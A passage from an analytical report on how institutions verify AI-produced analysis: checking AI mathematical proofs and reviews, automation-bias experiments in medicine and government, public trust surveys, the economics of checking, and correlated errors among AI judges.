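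By late November, nobody appeared to have published a count of results that outside mathematicians had confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell how often the model's confident answers are wrong.

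OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest subscription service. For 372 results, that is about 1,100 hours, or 47 days on one such system, leaving aside the failed attempts. If two specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, the checking would take about 28 years of work in total. Many of the problems are so specialised that only a few people could check the answers, and even they may struggle with the writing. A mathematician writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

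Machine-checked proofs reduce this work, but they can take considerable resources to produce. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the Lean version of an earlier 18-page OpenAI proof ran to 1.2 million lines because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. People also have to confirm that the formal proof matches the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match for OpenAI's separate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code proves the result, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

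In late October, OpenAI took the opposite approach with a 1,147-page physics proof, giving it to five physicists who want to be convinced before anyone publishes it. Waiting to publish protects other researchers from a flawed result, but also prevents anyone outside the group from finding any flaws.

### AI as an extra reviewer

If AI can write papers faster than people can read them, perhaps it can also review them. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that "reviewer agents" could look for inconsistent methods and verify claims. The clearest use is checking references. Before a human reviewer sees the paper, a program can look up every title and ask the author for a copy of anything it can't find. The author can then clear up a false alarm in a few minutes instead of having the paper rejected.

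The evidence is more limited for errors in the argument itself. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by giving AI reviewers clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. A panel judged whether each problem the AI reviewers raised was real. For all but two systems, both built on open-weights models, fewer than 9% of the objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false. In machine learning, six of the nine systems stayed below 10%, and the other three ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. An author could tolerate those rates. But a system that raises only safe objections would also have few false alarms, so editors also need to know how many serious errors each system misses.

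Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but buried the decisive ones among minor complaints. The AI reviewers mostly recommended a "weak reject", while the experts saw no case for acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so the test can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

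*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites two studies of AI-assisted peer review at real conferences. In the first, a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to human-written reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews, and researchers found the revised versions more informative in a blind comparison. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors. In the second, *The AI review lottery*, Russo Latona and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. If that holds elsewhere, reviewers who let AI form their judgement will let more weak papers through.

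These results favour using AI to add objections for a human reviewer to weigh, but give little support for replacing the reviewer. Deciding which objections matter still takes some of the reviewer's time.

### From a weak paper to a policy document

In late 2025, Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. The World Bank advises governments, so its papers can influence policy, although nobody has reported that a government acted on this one.

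Review articles are a more common route. Officials rely on them because one article can summarise dozens of studies, and Topaz's team found that they had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Suppose an official preparing a briefing on sugar taxes cites a recent review article as evidence that the taxes reduce childhood obesity. The review bases this claim on three studies, but one doesn't exist and another measured only soft drink sales. As with the school breakfast briefing, a clerk who checks the official's footnote will find nothing wrong.

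Even on Topaz's low count, a briefing that cited 30 biomedical papers picked at random from early 2026 would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one with an invented reference. Most of those references would probably not affect the briefing. Misdescribed studies are the greater danger, and neither audit looked for them.

A clerk who also searches for the review's own sources may still be misled. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, and Zhao's team found a growing number of entries there for publications that don't exist. The team accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so its audit would have counted an invented study as real if enough authors had copied the citation from one another.

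## Experiments and surveys: how people review AI analysis and how far they trust it

Most institutional safeguards end with a person who reads the output and decides whether to accept it. An official edits Consult's list of themes, a judge reads a clerk's draft, and a forecaster adjusts a model's rainfall forecast. Experiments can show how well people do this, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Surveys record how much people say they trust AI.

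### Officials who receive advice

Some of the best-known experiments on public decisions were run in the Netherlands before language models became widespread. Researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). The researchers interpreted this as a lack of automation bias, but the result would be the same if people deferred too much to both.

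The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers call this tendency to follow advice when it fits existing beliefs "selective adherence."

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. But it took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade.

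Dutch police officers did show a form of selective adherence. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers tested officers with a mock system that recommended where to patrol or look for crime, and the officers followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these will ignore bad advice when their own judgement is sound, but they will also ignore good advice when their judgement is wrong. In a ministry, officials who already favour a policy might question an AI summary that counts against it and accept without question one that supports it.

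In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on officials' actual work. Adjudicators in Colorado decide whether people qualify for unemployment benefit, and often have to ask the claimant and the employer follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit. In a randomised trial on real past cases, a quality assurance team assessed questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators using it and by adjudicators working without it.

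The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But it improved neither quality nor efficiency compared with adjudicators who worked unaided in the same trial. Those adjudicators may have written better questions than usual because they knew someone would assess their work, or because they had no backlog to clear. An agency that had relied on staff opinions and old files would probably have adopted the tool for benefits the trial didn't find.

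The tool may still have made decisions more consistent across adjudicators, which matters to a claimant whose benefit depends on which adjudicator gets the file. Privacy rules limited the researchers to open models that could run inside the agency's system, so a stronger commercial model might have done better.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers measure automation bias directly by planting errors in AI advice and seeing who follows them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a trial from the summer of 2025. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM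 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average on diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

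The trial was small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled doctors, six more than the results cover. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap between the groups comes from the help that good advice gave. That comparison can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were unaided.

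In the Pakistan trial, 20 hours of training were not enough to protect doctors from AI errors, much as training didn't prevent Deloitte's errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

An older experiment on images found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

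*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first on their own and then with the AI's advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The researchers counted those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%. But this error was possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those assessments must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under it.

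*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measures how often people followed an AI's recommendation, counting only cases in which the AI was wrong. On an identification task, cadets at the United States Military Academy followed the wrong recommendation about 8% of the time, and members of the public did so about 18% of the time.

| Participants | Task | Result with wrong advice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
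| 44 doctors in Pakistan | Diagnose six written cases | Score of 73.3%, with errors in half the cases | 84.9% with unaltered advice |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rate mammograms | 19.8% correct | 79.7% with correct suggestions |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rate mammograms | 45.5% correct | 82.3% with correct suggestions |
| Pathology experts | Judge the share of tumour cells | 38 right answers abandoned | 560 assessments, not all with wrong advice |
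| Military cadets | Identification | 8.3% followed the advice | All cases with wrong advice |
| General public | Identification | 18.2% followed the advice | All cases with wrong advice |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would not give a general rate of automation bias. They do show that people don't accept everything a machine tells them, and that qualified reviewers don't reliably catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. If that applies to officials, they will defer most on cost estimates and long-range projections, and least on references they can look up.

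Reviewers can also miss what the AI leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an official makes an error of omission if a briefing on school breakfasts leaves out two trials that found no effect and the official never learns of them. The experiments in the table mainly measure errors of commission, and a test built around wrong answers would not detect this kind of error.

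### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is to show people how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Again, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

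Three language models from different families produced the ratings. They had a good chance of catching the errors because the researchers had planted them, and there was no particular reason to expect the three models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT goes wrong on its own, the other models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, so the light could be green despite the error. The trial therefore supports directing attention to doubtful cases more than it supports this way of finding them. It also can't show which cue helped, because the doctors saw them all together.

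Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance. It may also partly explain why the pathology experts, who gave their own answers first, seldom gave up a right one. Consult's reviewers saw the AI's answers first. Officials can't independently judge 50,000 responses, but they could judge a sample before looking at the tool's results. A minister's adviser could write down a rough estimate of a policy's cost before opening the AI's calculation.

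Explanations are less dependable. They didn't affect the Dutch police officers' trust, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* argues that they help only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. By that standard, a page number beside each claim in a summary should help, because the reader can open the page. A fluent explanation of why the summary is balanced probably won't help, because the reader would have to study the whole document to check it.

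The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Reviewers would still need to spend time on the doubtful cases.

### A person with AI against the better of the two

A reviewer who misses some errors may still be useful, so researchers also compare people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. The largest synthesis, by Michelle Vaccaro, Thomas Malone and colleagues, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them could have used modern language models.

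Both results can hold at once. Suppose an AI system sorts 90 of 100 benefit claims correctly and an official working alone gets 70 right. The official reviews the system's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting five errors but introducing ten new ones. That leaves 85 claims sorted correctly, more than the official gets alone but fewer than the system does.

team's correct answers = AI's correct answers + errors fixed − right answers spoiled = 90 + 5 − 10 = 85

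The official does much better with the system than without it, but the system would have done even better if nobody had changed its answers. A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more answers than they make wrong. This becomes harder as the system improves, because a larger share of its answers are already right.

The synthesis found that people and AI working together brought gains when the people were better than the AI at the task, and losses when the AI was better. In an MIT Sloan article, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Results also depended on the task, with teams losing accuracy when they made decisions and doing significantly better when they created content, such as text. Policy analysis involves both, so a department might gain from AI when drafting a consultation paper and lose when choosing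 between the options in it.

Studies with newer language models show a similar pattern in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study had 50 doctors, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% while those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

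These doctors seem to have given too little weight to good advice, whereas the doctors in Pakistan relied too heavily on bad advice. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one problem and worsen the other, so they need to know which answers to doubt.

Two later trials had better results for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores in a 2025 trial on patient care, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion across studies and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. It also found that AI improved the quality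 of medical documentation, while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26 to 36%. That many errors are particularly dangerous in a smoother document if the reviewer judges it by the writing.

An agency may still have reason to keep the reviewer where the AI scores higher. The tests score single answers to questions whose answers the researchers know, but an agency also needs someone who can explain a decision in court and notice when a case is unlike any in the test. If it keeps the reviewer to improve accuracy, it should measure the accuracy of all three arrangements, as the Colorado trial did. It also shouldn't assume that the existing human process is accurate. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of US food stamp denials are incorrect.

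### Whether people lose the skill to check

The participants in all these experiments had learned their profession largely without AI. Reviewers who have worked with AI for years may be less skilled. The most direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

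A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

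The usual reading is that doctors came to rely on the AI's markers and searched less well without them. But a before-and-after comparison attributes to AI everything else that changed at the same time. Three other explanations are plausible:

- The patients may have differed. If fewer of those examined later had adenomas, doctors would have found fewer with the same skill. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but could not adjust for what they hadn't recorded.
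- The doctors may have been busier. The centres carried out nearly 1,400 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before.
- The doctors may have been less attentive without having lost any skill. Someone who expects a marker to appear may scan the screen less actively, and might recover after a week without the system.

Comparing these centres with similar ones that did not adopt AI in the same months would have helped test the first two explanations. If detection had also fallen at the centres without AI, AI couldn't be the cause. To separate lost skill from lower attention, researchers would have to test the same doctors again after a longer period without AI. The study is a serious warning, but it doesn't establish that three months of AI use made doctors lose a skill that takes years to learn.

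There seems to be no equally direct evidence for policy analysts, lawyers or weather forecasters. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on office tasks in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood the material well, though they learned the least. Because this finding concerns people who are still learning, the threat may be greatest for junior analysts, who might never build the skills they need. They would also be unlikely to ask for more training, because they would feel they already understood the work.

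The Polish researchers could measure a decline because the centres had recorded how often doctors found adenomas before they started using AI. Ministries seldom record how many errors their analysts find in drafts. Unless a ministry tests its analysts before introducing a language model, it will have nothing to compare later results with.

### What people say about trust

The Met Office surveyed more than 6,000 British adults about weather forecasts. In its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, and about 40% with forecasts from AI. TechRadar's *most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, published in August 2026, reports that 30% were "very confident" in traditional methods and 11% in machine learning. TechRadar's totals, 87.7% and 49.4%, are higher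 than the Met Office's rounded figures, but the gap is about 40 points in both.

More respondents also expected physics-based forecasts to be accurate (78%) than AI ones (45%). But the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, roughly 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% expected physics-based ones to be. So about a third of the gap reflects unfamiliarity rather than a judgement that AI is worse.

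Most respondents were also rating something they had never knowingly used. The Met Office doesn't routinely include AI models in its forecasts. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism". The answers can't show what people would do if a presenter showed them the same map but an AI model had produced it.

Evidence on behaviour exists only for the current service. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew of the warning and 97% of those took action. These figures are also self-reported, but they describe something people had just done. People probably responded to the warning and the institution behind it without asking which model it came from. If so, blending in AI would change little at first, and a badly missed storm could matter more than any survey result.

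Trust in government use of AI is also low. In a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and that public bodies shouldn't use it (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

Officials are more positive. Dickinson, Hart and colleagues report in *Senior public servants think GenAI will boost productivity* that senior Australian public servants expected language models to raise productivity but worried about the risks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations in Europe and found high enthusiasm and "shadow" use, in which civil servants turn to commercial tools outside official channels. Thirty-one interviews can't show how common shadow use is, but an agency that asks only about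 approved tools will miss it.

The surveys suggest that people trust AI too little, while several experiments suggest that they trust it too much. The results conflict partly because researchers asked different people about different things. But the same person could also produce both results. Survey respondents judge AI in general, and doubting it takes no effort. In an experiment, as at work, the person has a specific, plausible answer on the screen, and doubting it means more work. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is unreliable may still accept its summary at the end of the working week. Public scepticism therefore does not guarantee that officials will check AI analysis.

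### How far the results apply to policy analysis

Most of the experiments come from medicine because it has many professionals with comparable training and cases with known diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies there still use written cases or structured tasks rather than real-time consultations.

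One trial in real clinics found less deference to AI than the laboratory results would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in five areas, from taking the patient's history to planning treatment. They concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, and it gave no sign that the chatbot had improved their decisions.

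Some features of policy work should make overreliance less likely than in these experiments. An analyst usually has more than 12 minutes per question, can ask colleagues, and may have to defend the result before a committee. Other features should make overreliance more likely. Policy analysts seldom learn whether they were right, whereas doctors and forecasters often do and can discover when to distrust a system. Analysts and their ministers also have preferences about the answer, so selective adherence is a greater risk in policy work than in reading mammograms.

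Errors are also much more frequent in the laboratory. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later images, and the doctors with flawed advice saw them in half of their cases. That gives participants many chances to become suspicious. If a system at work is wrong once in fifty briefings, a reviewer who has checked forty sound ones in a row has good reason to relax, and may then miss the bad one. Laboratory studies could therefore understate how often people miss rare errors.

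We shouldn't assume that the effects are as large in ministries as in medicine, but two more modest findings do carry over. Qualified people sometimes abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice, and their own opinion of a tool is a poor measure of its value. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on the use of behavioural science in public administration, likewise treats automation bias and selective adherence among policy staff as possibilities that need more research.

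Ministries could do some of that research themselves. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland ran a preregistered experiment on complex knowledge tasks. A ministry could give analysts old briefings on questions whose answers it now knows, after removing a study from one and a range of uncertainty from another. Some analysts would work with the AI's draft, some without it, and some would have to write down their own view before seeing it. To detect selective adherence, the ministry would also need some briefings whose errors support current policy and others whose errors count against it.

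## Theory: when checking pays and when checks share the same errors

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI advice, but they are worse at explaining why. Reviewers may miss errors partly because careful checking isn't worth the effort, at least to them.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the analysis contains an error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss this prevents, and c the cost of the check.

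Suppose an official reviews briefings written by a language model. A check takes half a day, costs £300 and finds 60% of errors, and a typical error costs the department £20,000. If one briefing in ten contains an error, a check avoids £1,200 in losses on average, four times its cost. If a better model makes an error in one briefing in a hundred, a check avoids only £120, less than it costs, so the official should stop checking. Checking breaks even when 2.5% of briefings contain an error.

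It can be right to stop checking. The better model, unchecked, costs the department £200 per briefing in errors, while the old one cost £1,100 even with checks. Near the break-even point, however, a small improvement in the model can let more errors through because the official stops checking. At an error rate of 2.6% she still checks, and about 1% of briefings reach the minister with an error. At 2.4% she stops, and the share that reach the minister with an error rises to 2.4%.

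*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. More capable AI can lower quality because workers change how much they delegate and verify. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, likewise predicts that people may produce worse results with a better algorithm because they are less attentive. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that an organisation that needs its staff's effort may therefore invest less in the AI's reliability. A public body could hardly defend deliberately buying a worse tool, and would do better to make checking easier.

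Checking is worth more when a few errors cause very large losses. Suppose one error in fifty costs £5 million, because it puts the wrong benefit rate into a regulation, and the rest cost £20,000 each. The average loss is then nearly £120,000, and a check is worth about £720 even at an error rate of 1%. But at that rate only one briefing in 5,000 contains a £5 million error, so an official who reviews 200 briefings a year would see one every 25 years on average. Judging from her own experience, she would stop checking. Her department would have to tell her which briefings could lead to a large loss.

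She also may not bear the loss herself. Suppose a missed error would only embarrass her, and she would pay £2,000 to avoid that. Even if one briefing in ten is wrong, a check is worth £120 to her. If she values half a day at £300 because other work is waiting, she will skip the check.

To make checking worthwhile for her, her employer would have to penalise each missed error by at least c/(p × d). That is £5,000 at an error rate of 10%, £50,000 at 1% and £500,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. An employer could avoid this by planting a known error in one briefing in twenty and removing it after the check. With an original error rate of 1%, about 6% of briefings would then contain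 an error, and a penalty of £8,400 would be enough.

Checking may also become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while verification becomes more expensive because results take longer to appear and experts are scarce. The argument is plausible for cost estimates and long projections, but not for references, which software can now look up cheaply. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same cost-benefit reasoning to account for earlier findings that explanations didn't reduce overreliance.

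The inequality assumes that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong, but they mostly find out by checking. Biswas (*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly either solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer or verified it. Those who accepted an answer unchecked came to think too highly of the AI. When the simulated people could also see colleagues skipping checks, which made skipping seem normal, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.51. It fell again when they could see colleagues verifying.

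A simplified version of the model shows how an office could tip from one habit to another. The share u of people who skip checks settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − g)))

Here s is how strongly colleagues' example influences people, g is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how sharply people respond to the difference. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and g = 0.3, the share of people in the office who skip checks can settle at either 7% or 93%, depending on where it starts. But in the full simulation, people differed from one another and the change was gradual. Biswas used no field data, so the model shows only that imitation could weaken checking.

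The effort of checking can't explain everything either. The doctors in the Pakistan trial missed planted errors in half of their cases. Careful checking would have been worth the effort there, though the doctors may not have known how frequent the errors were.

### How many references to look up

A reviewer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a document has N references, of which k are invented, the chance that n look-ups find at least one is

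P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For South Africa's draft AI policy, with 6 invented sources among 67, the first look-up misses with probability 61/67, the second with 60/66, and so on. Ten misses in a row have a probability of 36%, so ten look-ups succeed 64% of the time.

| Document | Ten look-ups | Twenty look-ups | Look-ups needed for a 95% chance |
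|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft, 6 of 67 | 64% | 89% | 26 |
| ENISA report, 26 of 492 | 42% | 67% | 53 |
| Hypothetical briefing, 1 of 60 | 17% | 33% | 57 |

Looking up twenty sources at five minutes each takes less than two hours. The sample has to be random, unlike the link-checking in the Deloitte case. Finding no invented sources is only moderately reassuring, since a sample of twenty from the South African draft would have missed every invented one one time in nine. But a single invented source is reason enough to check the whole list.

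These figures apply only to errors that a look-up can reveal. If the six bad references had been real studies that the draft misdescribed, each of the twenty look-ups would have found a real study, and the reviewer would have had to read the studies to detect the errors. If each study took 45 minutes to read and she noticed two in three misdescriptions, reading twenty would take 15 hours and give her about a 74% chance of finding at least one.

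Sampling references can't reveal omitted studies either, and it helps little with checking a cost estimate. A reviewer has six chances to notice a problem in a list with six invented references, but only one if the error in the estimate is a single faulty assumption.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

A department that doesn't trust one check can add another. If each misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is

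m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two checks that each miss 10% together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, they miss 5.5%. The second check then catches fewer than half of the errors that got past the first, instead of nine in ten.

Correlations of this size are realistic when AI checks AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If an office asks a second model to review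 a briefing, that model may likewise accept errors it would have made itself.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The formula gives a similar ratio. If two checks each miss 8% of errors, both would miss 0.6% if they were independent and 4.8% at that correlation.

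The number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

so these three models are worth about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine older models from seven companies were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed. The comparable figure for human judges was 4.0 to 5.8, so people share errors too, but less.

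Choosing models for their differences does not always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined frontier models with small open ones, the panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. On a set of safety questions, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that they tended to make the same mistakes. The paper suggests several reasons, such as overly literal reading and shared training data, but its results could not separate them.

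A second check helps most when it works differently from the first, for instance by searching a library catalogue or redoing a calculation from the data. If an AI checker misses 10% of invented references and a clerk with a catalogue misses 2% for unrelated reasons, the two together miss 0.2%. A human reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer is a less independent check.

Shared errors also matter when many agencies use one model. Suppose 40 councils each ask a language model how a new housing rule applies, and the answer is wrong 5% of the time. On average two councils get it wrong, whether they use one model or 40 unrelated ones. With unrelated models, a tenant's lawyer can point out that those two councils disagree with the other 38. With a single model, there is a 95% chance that every council is right and a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong in the same way, so comparing their answers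 can't expose the error. But once somebody finds the error, correcting the single model fixes it for every council.

People turned down by one agency may also be unable to get an independent second opinion from another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, so treating the whole gap as error would overstate the harm.

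### Relying on what no one person can check

Even a ministry with excellent checks has to take much of its analysis on trust. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this can be rational. A layperson with no evidence for a claim may still have good reason to believe that an expert has that evidence. She can't avoid this dependence by studying the subject herself, because her quick inquiry would be less reliable than the expert's long one. If she checks the expert's reputation, she has to rely on other experts.

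Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number, and no one person could have done the experiment. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, nobody would know the result. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no single member does.

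Hardwig adds two conditions that matter for AI. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, dishonest or unwilling to admit a mistake, and the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A physicist can ask the colleague who measured the particle tracks. When a language model produces an estimate that a reform will save £40 million, it is possible that nobody has done the inquiry. If so, Hardwig's argument gives the minister no reason to defer. A good record on similar estimates would give her a reason to trust the model, but as an instrument rather than an expert.

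Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about what such trust does to scientists. They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well.
- They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- They may regard the tools as free of any point of view, although the tools reflect the views of their developers and training data.

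More accurate models wouldn't cure these illusions, because people are mistaken about their own understanding, and better tools could even strengthen that mistake. In experiments that support the general mechanism, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some of these illusions are older than AI. The narrowing of research is harder to establish, although the *Nature* study of AI users found a modest reduction in topics, which fits Messeri and Crockett's prediction.

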